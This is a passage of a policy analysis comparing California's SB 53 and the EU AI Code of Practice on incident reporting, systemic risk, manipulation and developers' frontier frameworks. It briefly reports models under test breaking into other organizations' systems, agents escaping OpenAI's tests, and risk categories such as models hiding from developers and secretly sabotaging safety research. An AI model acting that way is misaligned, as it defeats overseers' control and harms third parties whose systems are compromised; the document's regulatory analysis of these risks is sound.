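A Commission official quoted by The Indian Express described the early contacts with both companies as bilateral and left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". A private briefing may contain everything a formal report would, but it isn't clear that it satisfies Article 55. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki, though he wouldn't give the date, according to ABC Color. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

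One reason to file in doubtful cases is that a report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing. The Code's signatories recognize this in a recital, and act legal notes that the Commission takes the same position. However, a report gives the AI Office a reason to ask further questions.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. The investigation is at an early stage, and Mondaq explains that requests for information are a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings.

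Outsiders can't easily find out whether a company has reported an incident in California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, according to KQED, but that doesn't mean it filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

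The state has since tried to get the facts in other ways. Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September and sued in November. His office said the company still hadn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

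### Whether to report before anyone gets hurt

Arnold and Llerena argue that officials need incident reports to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the state laws require a report only if those things are already true. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when no harm results, along with events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. Since a report under SB 53 needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, they think the state could ask for many more reports with little added burden.

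The Office of Emergency Services is right that not every security incident at an AI company deserves a report. Models under test misbehave constantly, and a rule covering every surprise would make the few important reports hard to find. But a duty to report whenever a model gets into another organization's systems without permission would avoid most of the unimportant reports, and would still cover the Hugging Face incident and all three of Anthropic's breaches.

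Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September he and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves, with independent checks, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments. Ziosi and others conclude in their Carnegie report that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

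OpenAI now wants a stricter law too. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description well, and the description doesn't depend on injuries, deception or catastrophic risk. But the quoted proposal covers only monitoring, which wouldn't by itself require companies to report what they find to the state.

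## Harm to society and to fundamental rights

A model that marks down older job applicants or makes sexual images of real people can harm thousands without killing anyone or breaking into a computer. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not cover such harms. Signatories of the EU's Code must consider them but can leave most of them out of the full assessment. The experts who drafted the Code changed their position on this more than once.

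### How the Code's list changed

The Commission published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. In the table, "always" means that signatories had to treat the risk as systemic. "Consider" means that they had to take it into account when looking for further risks, and "optional" means that they could choose whether to do so.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
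|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyber offence, loss of control | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Manipulation | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Always | Always | Optional | Consider |
| Privacy | Optional | Consider | Optional | Consider |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Consider | Optional | Consider |
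| Public mental health | Not named | Not named | Not named | Consider |
| Concentration of power | Not named | Not named | Not named | Consider |

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put large-scale discrimination on the same list as biological weapons. Its very broad entry on manipulation included election interference, loss of trust in the media, and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge", which might mean millions of students learning the same thin account of the French Revolution from one chatbot. The draft left open how to treat sexual imagery and asked participants for their views.

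The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept discrimination on the main list but limited it to discrimination that comes from a model's own tendencies. The draft would cover a model that rejected tenants of a certain religion in thousands of applications without being told to, but not one that a landlord had told to reject them, because that would be intentional misuse.

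The second draft also explained that the drafters had chosen risks for the main list by considering whether a provider could assess the risk at the model level, whether anyone had already shown how, and whether international frameworks recognized it. These criteria favor risks that companies already test for, but discrimination met them well enough to stay on the list in December 2024.

Three months later, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved discrimination from the main list to a list of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, sexual imagery and democratic processes. The chairs of the drafting groups wanted the main list to focus on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They also thought that other laws dealt better with some of the risks they had removed, and named the AI Act's own rules for AI systems,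 the EU's data-protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which governs how the largest online platforms compete. The chairs emphasized that they considered the removed risks serious.

### The legislators' letter

Civil society groups objected within days. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 mentions bias, discrimination and privacy. In a joint letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025), participants in the drafting objected especially to making protections against child sexual abuse material voluntary. CAIDP, an AI policy organization that had joined three of the working groups, said the draft moved further from the spirit of the Act.

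The most authoritative objection came from people who had negotiated the Act, who wrote to the Commission on 25 March. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* that they thought the new hierarchy of risks contradicted the law. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the Act; Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states as a Spanish minister; and current and former members of the Parliament from four political groups.

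They wrote that voluntary assessment of risks to rights and democracy "was never the intention" of the deal they had struck. In their view, the drafters had confused the question of which models to regulate with the question of which risks providers must assess. They argued that capabilities help determine whether a model is powerful or widespread enough to regulate, but that its provider should then look for any systemic risk to health, safety, rights or society, whether or not the risk comes from advanced capabilities. They cited the Digital Services Act as a comparison, which keeps the two questions separate.

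This reading doesn't fit the text very well, though it would make the law more protective. In Article 3(65), the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describe the risk itself. A different article already sets out which models to regulate, so these words would be redundant if they only repeated that test. Courts also give less weight to negotiators' memories of what they meant than to the words they agreed on. The letter's best evidence is Recital 110. It's hard to see why legislators gave ordinary bias and false content as examples there if these can never be systemic.

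The signatories also argued that a code of practice can't narrow what legislators decided. That is true, and under the third draft's preamble, gaps in the Code didn't free a provider from its duty under the Act to assess systemic risks. But most companies would have looked to the Code to find out what that duty was, so they often wouldn't have assessed a risk that the Code made optional.

The chairs don't appear to have published a detailed reply. Marietje Schaake, who chaired a working group, told Fortune (2025) that the letter had strong wording on the law's scope and suggested language for the Code. She said the drafters looked forward to further discussions. The Commission said it would respond in due course. Benifei told Fortune he thought the signatories' points had been considered and that there was "space for improvement".

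A report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, accused large technology companies of pushing the Commission to weaken the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission opposing the Code.

### What the final Code restored

The drafters gave the letter's signatories much of what they wanted. The final Code has no optional list. Developers that sign the Code "will draw upon" its examples when they compile their candidate risks, and the drafters added public mental health and concentration of power to those examples. In Zacherl's copy, the list of dangerous capabilities also has a new entry for capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights".

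Benifei said that legislators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights but that model providers had also won important concessions (quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). He and Michael McNamara, another member of the Parliament, called the Code a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they acknowledged pressure from lobbying and geopolitics but thought the Code had struck a balance.

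ALLAI, a Dutch organization that took part in the drafting, went further. Its *GPAI Code of Practice* is only half right to praise the final text for removing the distinction between selected and other risks and for no longer treating rights as secondary. The drafters kept the same four selected risks and renamed them "specified" risks. A signatory must carry those four through the whole process, while discrimination still has to qualify as specific to frontier capabilities.

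The chairs therefore accepted the legislators' list but not their interpretation of the law. They still treated the link to frontier capabilities as the core of the definition.

That link is likely to exclude sexual imagery first. People can make fake nude pictures with small image generators that run on a home computer, so a provider could easily argue that the danger isn't specific to the frontier. The same argument applies to false content in general. Mental-health harm is a closer case. Lonely people became attached to fairly crude chatbots, but a model that remembers a user's life for years and talks in a convincing voice may create a different kind of dependence. Concentration of power meets the requirement most easily, because its danger comes from having abilities that nobody else has.

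A signatory may have to report a harm as an incident even if it had decided that the harm wasn't a systemic risk of its model. The third draft's reporting rules covered serious harm to a person's health, and the final version specifies "mental and/or physical". Suppose a provider concludes that emotional dependence isn't a systemic risk of its model, and perhaps never tests for it, and a user then has a severe breakdown after months of conversations with the model. If the model's involvement led to the breakdown, the provider must report it to the AI Office within 15 days of learning of that involvement.

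ALLAI's remaining objection is that providers decide for themselves how much systemic risk is acceptable, even for risks that stay on the list. It can't see when releasing a model with a demonstrated ability to spread discrimination at scale would be acceptable, and it wants providers to show what public benefit justifies the risk. Its position that every systemic risk is unacceptable would, taken literally, stop almost any release, because no provider can reduce the chance of harm to zero. But asking providers to show a benefit is reasonable, because a risk worth taking for a cancer treatment may not be worth taking for a slightly better chatbot.

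### Why the state laws leave these harms out

The March, July and September 2025 versions of SB 53 all left discrimination, manipulation and sexual imagery out of their definitions of risk. The best-documented reason is the expert group's advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what already exists without it. For example, employers discriminated long before they had AI, but few people without training could make a nerve agent.

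There are probably other reasons. A law that defines harm by deaths, injuries and dollars can't easily cover lost rights. If 40,000 people don't get interviews because of their age, nobody can convert that into a number of serious injuries. A law about persuasion would also run into the First Amendment, which protects a great deal of political speech, including much that is misleading. And California had separate bills for some of these harms. Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, two weeks after SB 53.

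The main argument for leaving these harms out of a frontier law is that other laws can address them better, as the Code's chairs argued in their third draft. Sexual imagery is the clearest example. A law that applies only to the largest models would miss the small image generators that people use to make it, so even a strict one would do little for the victims.

The argument is weaker when the better law isn't in force. When the chairs relied on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in March 2025, those rules were due to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules that were supposed to deal with biased hiring tools will therefore apply at least 16 months later than the chairs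 expected.

Critics reply that these rules put harms that might never happen ahead of harms people already suffer. Eunews quoted Thibaut Bruttin, the director general of Reporters Without Borders, as saying that the Code contained no concrete provision against "the proven dangers that AI poses to access to reliable information". The California Assembly's privacy committee had accepted that some of the harms SB 53 omits were already happening.

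Whether the proven harms are neglected depends on what legislators do in other laws. California passed its chatbot law in the same session as SB 53, so one didn't displace the other. In Europe the record is mixed, since one package of amendments both postponed the high-risk rules and banned some sexual imagery. The criticism is more persuasive when applied to work within a company. If a provider has 30 people to evaluate a model before release, and the Code requires measurable tiers for four risks, they will spend most of their time on those four.

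### Which other laws apply

A harm that falls outside the definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk can still be illegal. The table lists the main laws that apply to such harms, but it isn't complete. Most of these laws apply more to the person or company that uses an AI system, or sells it for a particular purpose, than to the developer of the underlying model.

| Harm | EU | United States |
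|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Equality and data-protection law; AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027 | Civil rights law; Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment; New York City's bias audits of hiring tools |
| Sexual abuse imagery | Criminal law; AI Act ban from 2 December 2026 | Criminal law; the federal Take It Down Act |
| Mental-health harm | AI Act ban on exploiting vulnerable people; Digital Services Act on large platforms | Companion-chatbot laws in California and New York |
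| Manipulation | AI Act ban on harmful manipulative techniques | Fraud and consumer-protection law |
| Threats to elections | Digital Services Act on large platforms; AI Act's high-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes, from December 2027 | Some state laws on election deepfakes |
| Concentration of power | Competition law; Digital Markets Act | Antitrust law |

California's companion-chatbot law is designed for one harm and applies whatever the size of the model. A company that offers a chatbot for companionship must have a procedure to stop it from encouraging suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. The company must also make clear that the chatbot isn't human if users might otherwise be misled, and at least every three hours it must remind users it knows to be children to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

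SB 53's duties would add little protection for a suicidal 15-year-old. His parents might learn from a transparency report that the company had assessed its model for biological weapons risks, whereas the chatbot law requires the company to act during the conversation. But the chatbot law applies only to certain products. If 40 companies build companion chatbots on a model that tends to agree with delusions, each company has to discover that tendency for itself.

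The EU's ban on AI-made sexual abuse imagery, which applies from 2 December 2026, covers material showing children and intimate images of adults made without their consent. The ban makes the Code's long argument about such imagery less important, because legislators can ban a harm without deciding whether it is specific to frontier capabilities.

The AI Act's older bans have applied since February 2025. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Another covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect. A debt-collection chatbot that frightens confused pensioners into paying money they don't owe would probably break both. But these bans apply to a particular system and what it does to people, so they don't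 require a model's provider to study in advance what others might do with the model.

### What falls between the laws

Some harms fit none of these laws well. One is a milder form of the hiring bias that the Code's frontier test can exclude. If 200 hiring tools use the same model and it scores applicants over 50 slightly lower, each tool's effect may be too small for its maker to detect, though the total could be large. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor employment law requires the model's provider to look for this bias.

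Another is the homogenization of knowledge, which appeared only in the first draft. If half the country's teachers, journalists and civil servants drafted their work with the same model, they might all leave out the same things. Nobody would have deceived them, and no victim could sue. Perhaps law is the wrong tool for this, since a regulator that decided which ideas were too uniform would be more dangerous than the uniformity. But it's possible that nobody will measure the effect unless the law requires it.

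Concentration of power is the most serious gap. Competition law deals with companies that dominate a market, which is only part of the problem. A company could also keep its best model for itself and use it to outmaneuver regulators, or a president could use a model to replace officials who would have refused an illegal order. Constitutional law may forbid the president's actions, but none of the laws in the table requires anyone to assess beforehand whether a model would make those actions easier.

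The Code requires signatories to consider this risk, which no state law does. But a provider must then judge whether it is itself becoming too powerful, and the people writing the assessment work for those who would hold the power. An outside evaluator would therefore add much more credibility here than in assessments of chemical risks, where the company has no reason to want the bad outcome.

### Harmful manipulation

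Manipulation is the only societal harm that stayed on the Code's main list in every version, though its definition changed considerably. It is also the only one of the Code's four specified risks with no counterpart in SB 53.

The first draft covered large-scale persuasion and disinformation. The second limited this to manipulation specific to advanced capabilities. The third shifted the focus to individual decisions. It covered distorting a person's behavior so that they made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, where this was likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. It gave large-scale fraud as an example. It also treated the risk as existing unless a provider could rule it out "without reasonable doubt".

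The final text covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The inclusion of beliefs matters for elections, because a campaign that persuades two million people that a vote was rigged has distorted their beliefs even if none of them acts on it. The final text no longer includes the strict standard of proof or the express requirement of significant harm, but the distortion must target either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

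The hardest word to interpret in the definition is "distortion". Suppose a charity uses a model to talk to a million people about malaria, giving each of them accurate facts tailored to what they care about. The campaign uses persuasion and personalized targeting, which the definition lists as means of manipulation, but it's hard to see what it distorts. If the model also pretends to be a nurse, people trust the same facts for a false reason. That version looks much more like manipulation, because the Code gives particular weight to influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect.

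SB 53 covers manipulation only as a means to another harm the law lists. If an unsupervised model persuaded thousands of people to send it $1.2 billion, that could be theft by false pretense. If it convinced the same people that a safe vaccine was poison, and 500 of them died of the disease, there would probably be no catastrophic risk, because misinforming people about a vaccine isn't on the law's list of crimes. A prosecutor could argue that this was murder, but would need to show something close to an intention to kill.

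### How persuasive models are

The claim that models can manipulate people used to rest mostly on speculation, but there is now better evidence that they can persuade. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford released a preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

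The study is important because it compares chatbots with experts. Critics could previously say that a chatbot only had to beat an amateur or a leaflet. The donations matter too, because people often tell researchers they've changed their minds when they haven't, but are less likely to give away money just to be polite.

The study is weaker evidence of large-scale harm. Persuading someone to donate isn't manipulation unless the persuader deceives them or bypasses their judgment. People who agree to take part in an experiment are also paying attention, while most voters close a political chatbot they didn't ask for. A donation takes a minute, but a vote may come weeks after the conversation, when the voter has heard the other side.

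Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot changes the vote of 1 in 200 people who talk to it, and a canvasser changes 1 in 600. This assumes that the donation result carries over to votes. To move 50,000 votes, the chatbot needs 10 million conversations and the canvassers need 30 million. If each canvasser has 40 conversations a day over a 100-day campaign, the campaign needs 7,500 canvassers, which few campaigns could afford. The chatbot needs no staff, but the campaign still has to find 10 million people willing to talk to it. If 1 in 100 people who see an advertisement for the chatbot start a conversation, the campaign has to show the advertisement a billion times.

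A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have this problem. If 100 million voters use it and a slight slant in its answers changes the vote of 1 in 2,000, that also moves 50,000 votes. The slanted chatbot is one-tenth as persuasive as the one in the first example, but it has ten times the audience. In their letter of March 2025, the negotiators warned about providers adopting more extreme political positions, and their concern with reach looks well founded here. An old model with a huge audience could do more damage than a far more capable one that hardly anyone uses. The Code exempts manipulation from its frontier test, so a signatory can't dismiss the slanted chatbot by arguing that older models could do the same. But the Code applies only to providers of the most advanced models.

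The study may also affect the tiers that signatories set. Each signatory must define at least one level of manipulation that its model hasn't reached. A company might have chosen "as persuasive as a professional canvasser", thinking its model was far from that level. If Hackenburg and colleagues are right, current systems may be past it, and the company would need a higher tier. It isn't obvious what that should be, because few groups of people are left to compare the models with. A tier based on deception might be more useful. It could be defined by how many people still believe a false claim a month after a model has argued for it.

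A model can influence a major decision by persuading just one powerful person, such as a central banker preparing for an interest-rate decision or a general judging whether a radar signal is a missile. Such people have staff who argue with them, which may make them harder to mislead than the public, but that protection weakens if the staff consult the same model.

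## What developers assess under each definition

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the EU. The document is the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and also the public summary of the framework that the Code requires. It uses "systemic risk" for the dangers in both laws, so it shows which definition a company follows when it has to comply with both.

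OpenAI's list of risks mostly follows the Code and copies much of its wording. It covers cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cyber offense includes lowering the barriers for attackers, whoever directs the attack. OpenAI has therefore promised to assess whether a model could help a gang destroy $2 billion worth of warehouse records, although SB 53 probably doesn't require that.

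This may give the EU's definition some legal force in California. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that violates its own framework, and OpenAI states that this document is its framework under SB 53. If OpenAI skipped its tests for human-directed cyberattacks, the state could argue that it had violated the framework. OpenAI could reply that penalties apply only to the framework's commitments on catastrophic risk. A company could avoid this dispute by writing a separate document for each law.

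The same document puts California's list of autonomous crimes under loss of control, where it fits awkwardly. An agent that sends 300 forged invoices on its user's instructions is committing theft, but nobody has lost control of it. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control measure how well a model works alone and how well it hides from its developer. Forging invoices doesn't require hiding from the developer, so a model that is very good at theft might still be in a low tier.

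### Statutory numbers and capability tiers

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 "fatalities", or $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI's definition isn't exhaustive, so it doesn't exclude injuries, but an employee who read only this document might think that an attack that seriously injured 70 people but killed no one fell below the threshold.

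The numbers don't appear again after the definition. OpenAI decides what to do about a model by placing it in a tier, and no tier mentions deaths or dollars. The top two tiers for the best-developed categories are roughly these:

| | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
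| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |

The statutory numbers seem to have little effect on these tiers. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new document lowers both figures by more than 95 percent, yet its two upper tiers for cyber and biological risks are almost word for word the same.

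For the worst dangers, developers can reasonably test what a model can do without predicting how many people would die. A model that can guide a novice through growing a lethal bacterium might contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000, depending mostly on what the attacker does with the bacterium. The developer can test for the capability, which is the same in both cases.

But a capability tier gives little information about probability. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.5 percent to 2 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 5 percent to about 18 percent. If only one group tries, the chance rises only to 2 percent. The model is in the same tier in both cases, but the risk to the public is very different. SB 53 covers risks that are foreseeable and material, and the Code calls for an estimate of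 probability, so assigning a tier does not complete the developer's assessment under either.

To judge whether a model provides meaningful help, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In the earlier example of novices using a new chatbot, this baseline puts the uplift at about 17 in 100, rather than 2. This is the stricter choice, and it fits SB 53's rule that other foundation models don't count as public sources. Because the baseline is fixed, it also captures the combined effect of many small improvements.

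Both laws' definitions include nuclear and radiological weapons, but OpenAI has no developed tiers for them. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, and that attackers would struggle to get the material. The August version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer, omits both kinds of weapon. METR excludes radiological weapons because they would probably kill relatively few people. That reason is weaker under SB 53, because an attack that killed three people but left a business district too contaminated to use could easily cause more than $1 billion in property losses.

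In the same template, the tier for chemical and biological weapons does use a casualty figure. It refers to mass casualties, which METR defines as more than 100 deaths, though EU law sets no such number. To check whether a model has reached the tier, the developer compares its scores on biology tests with those of three existing models whose developers had already taken precautions, including Claude Opus 4. The developer relies on test scores because it can't measure deaths before release, so changing the figure from 100 deaths to 50 would probably leave every test the same.

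### Five companies' frameworks

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists measures from the Code alongside several developers' frameworks and dates each version. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 is dated 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Meta's version 1.1 is dated 14 July and xAI's 20 August. The three frameworks therefore show what the companies chose to assess before California required them to.

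Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", which resemble OpenAI's tiers and mark the points at which a model could do severe harm without further protections. Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes and asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" someone to bring one about. That test is harder to meet than SB 53's material contribution test. If a rival's model already gave the same help with a chemical weapon, Meta could conclude that its own model enabled nothing unique. Under SB 53, the rival's model wouldn't count as a public source.

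xAI is unusual in setting numerical limits on how its models behave. In August 2025 it aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with a weapon. An official can check that figure more easily than a phrase like "meaningful assistance", but it measures the safeguard and not the harm. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who rephrased a question 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting one. (Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can block an account that keeps trying.)

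Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to detail its plans for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The announcement lists cyber offense, weapons, AI sabotage and loss of control as risks. Neither law names sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the company that runs it, for example by weakening safety research. Some sabotage would still fall under loss of control.

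| Company and document | Risks | Threshold | Relation to the laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | The Code's four specified risks | Capability tiers for three of them; 50 deaths or $1 billion in the definition only | Written for SB 53 and the Code |
| Anthropic, announcement of its Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Cyber offense, weapons, sabotage, loss of control | Its own capability tiers | Written for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements"; signed the Code |
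| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models resisting control | Its own capability levels | Predates SB 53; Google signed the Code |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Predates SB 53; Meta refused the Code |
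| xAI, Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Rates of dangerous or dishonest answers in tests | Predates SB 53; xAI signed one chapter of the Code |

By August 2025 more than 20 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which gives it the same commitments on systemic risk as OpenAI, but it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but Article 55 still applies to the company.

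### Manipulation

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the clearest sign that a law changed what a company wrote. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI published a persuasion rating for GPT-4o, which barely reached "medium". The April 2025 version of the framework dropped the category and left persuasion mainly to the company's usage rules and misuse investigations. After OpenAI signed the Code, manipulation returned in the May 2026 document.

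Manipulation returned in a weaker form. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for this risk. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out a method for manipulation. The Code requires measurable tiers for all four. The document is only a public summary, so OpenAI may have given the AI Office tiers that it hasn't published. In 2024, readers could look up how persuasive OpenAI thought its model was, but the 2026 framework doesn't include that information.

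OpenAI's definition is also slightly narrower than the Code's. The Code covers distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" and mentions people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's definition starts from distorted behavior and concentrates on influence operations, election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. Public opinion presumably includes beliefs, but using a model to mislead one general about a radar signal isn't obviously a campaign.

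OpenAI argues that monitoring after release often works better against manipulation than tests before release. This is probably right for organized campaigns. If 500 accounts use a model to write the same false story in different voices, the company can see the pattern in its logs, and no laboratory test would have revealed it. But manipulation can also come from the model itself. If it gives 100 million people slightly slanted answers about an election, monitoring users will turn up no suspicious accounts. Before release, developers can test for slanted answers and measure how many people a model persuades of something false.

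Google DeepMind did set a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, covering models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Two months later the company reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model hadn't reached that level, which at least gives outsiders a result to dispute. The company set the level about ten weeks after the final Code came out, which suggests that the Code had some influence, but Google DeepMind's researchers had already been publishing work on AI persuasion.

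Anthropic signed the Code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU. Its announcement doesn't mention this risk, but the omission proves little because the announcement is mainly about a California law that doesn't cover manipulation.

Even specialists seem to find it hard to write a tier for manipulation. METR's August template proposes detailed tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research and sabotage, but for manipulation it has a placeholder for the developer to replace with a measurable tier.

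### Risks beyond the four

Signatories of the Code must also look for risks beyond the four specified ones, but OpenAI's framework lists only those four. OpenAI considers whether frontier capabilities create a risk of "severe harm", a phrase that appears in neither Article 3(65) nor SB 53. A signatory can legitimately consider discrimination or mental health and conclude that neither qualifies, but OpenAI doesn't state in its public document which other risks it considered or why it left them out.

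Under METR's template, the developer would publish that information in its model cards, the reports that accompany new models. This is one of the template's more useful ideas. If a developer wrote that it had considered age bias in hiring and dropped it because older models were just as biased, researchers could test whether the older models were.

The template gave less detail on the broader risks in November 2025 than it had in August. In the August version, METR told developers to review risks to health, safety, rights and society, with examples such as critical infrastructure, freedom of expression, non-human welfare, economic security and concentration of power. The comparison of the two versions shows that METR kept the general instruction in November but dropped the examples. METR also added a condition from the AI Act, that a risk could spread at scale across the value chain.

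The November version was METR's first to draw on SB 53 as well. It has a key showing which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53, and which come from none of these, and it adds a section on reporting risks from internal use. It kept the four specified risks in full. SB 53 did not require METR to delete the examples, and its staff may just have wanted a shorter document. Still, a company that copied the November template would have one less reminder to consider free expression.

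The template shows only how a well-informed outsider thought a company could write for the EU's definition, and a real company might do better or worse.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' published frameworks against risk management criteria and found that, in late 2025, most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. This weakens the case that a broad definition makes companies look for unforeseen dangers. The scores date from before the Commission could enforce the rules, so companies may have improved since.

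Companies do test for some societal harms outside these frameworks. They report these tests in system cards, which are published with a model and describe its abilities and how it was tested. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 included tests for child safety, political bias and discrimination, and OpenAI's cards have included similar tests. The frameworks require stronger protections before release if a model crosses a weapons threshold, but no published threshold requires a company to stop the release if a model scores slightly worse on a discrimination test, so someone has to decide whether the result matters.

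### Testing that began before the laws

The companies' assessments match the laws quite well on weapons and cyberattacks, but the companies were already assessing these risks before the laws existed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes back to September 2023, two years before SB 53, and OpenAI began its own framework the same year. By May 2025 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use such weapons, and it was already activating stronger protections as a precaution.

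The companies also influenced the laws. Anthropic described the required frameworks as building on its own policy when it announced that it would sign the Code. OpenAI credits METR with first proposing the general approach. When legislators require what the leading companies already do, those companies will appear to comply from the first day, whether or not the law changes what they do.

A better test is what companies did only after a law required it. OpenAI's handling of manipulation is one example. Another is that OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a document for regulators separate from their older voluntary policy. OpenAI still calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the governance framework allows the Preparedness Framework to define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and issued a new version in February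 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

This separation limits which promises SB 53 can enforce. A company must follow its compliance framework until it publishes a change and its reasons, so Anthropic's argument that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition grows is true of promises in that framework. But if a stricter promise appears only in the voluntary policy, the company can drop it without breaking its SB 53 framework. The ban on misleading statements would still apply if the company claimed to be following it.

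The laws may matter more for companies that had done less beforehand. A developer with no published policy before 2026 had to write one for SB 53, while Anthropic mostly had to reorganize existing material. Meta's 2025 framework covered neither manipulation nor loss of control. SB 53 requires large developers to address models that evade control. If a later Meta framework added loss of control, that would be better evidence of the law's effect than another chapter on biological weapons from Anthropic, though Meta might have added it for other reasons, such as the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in 2026.

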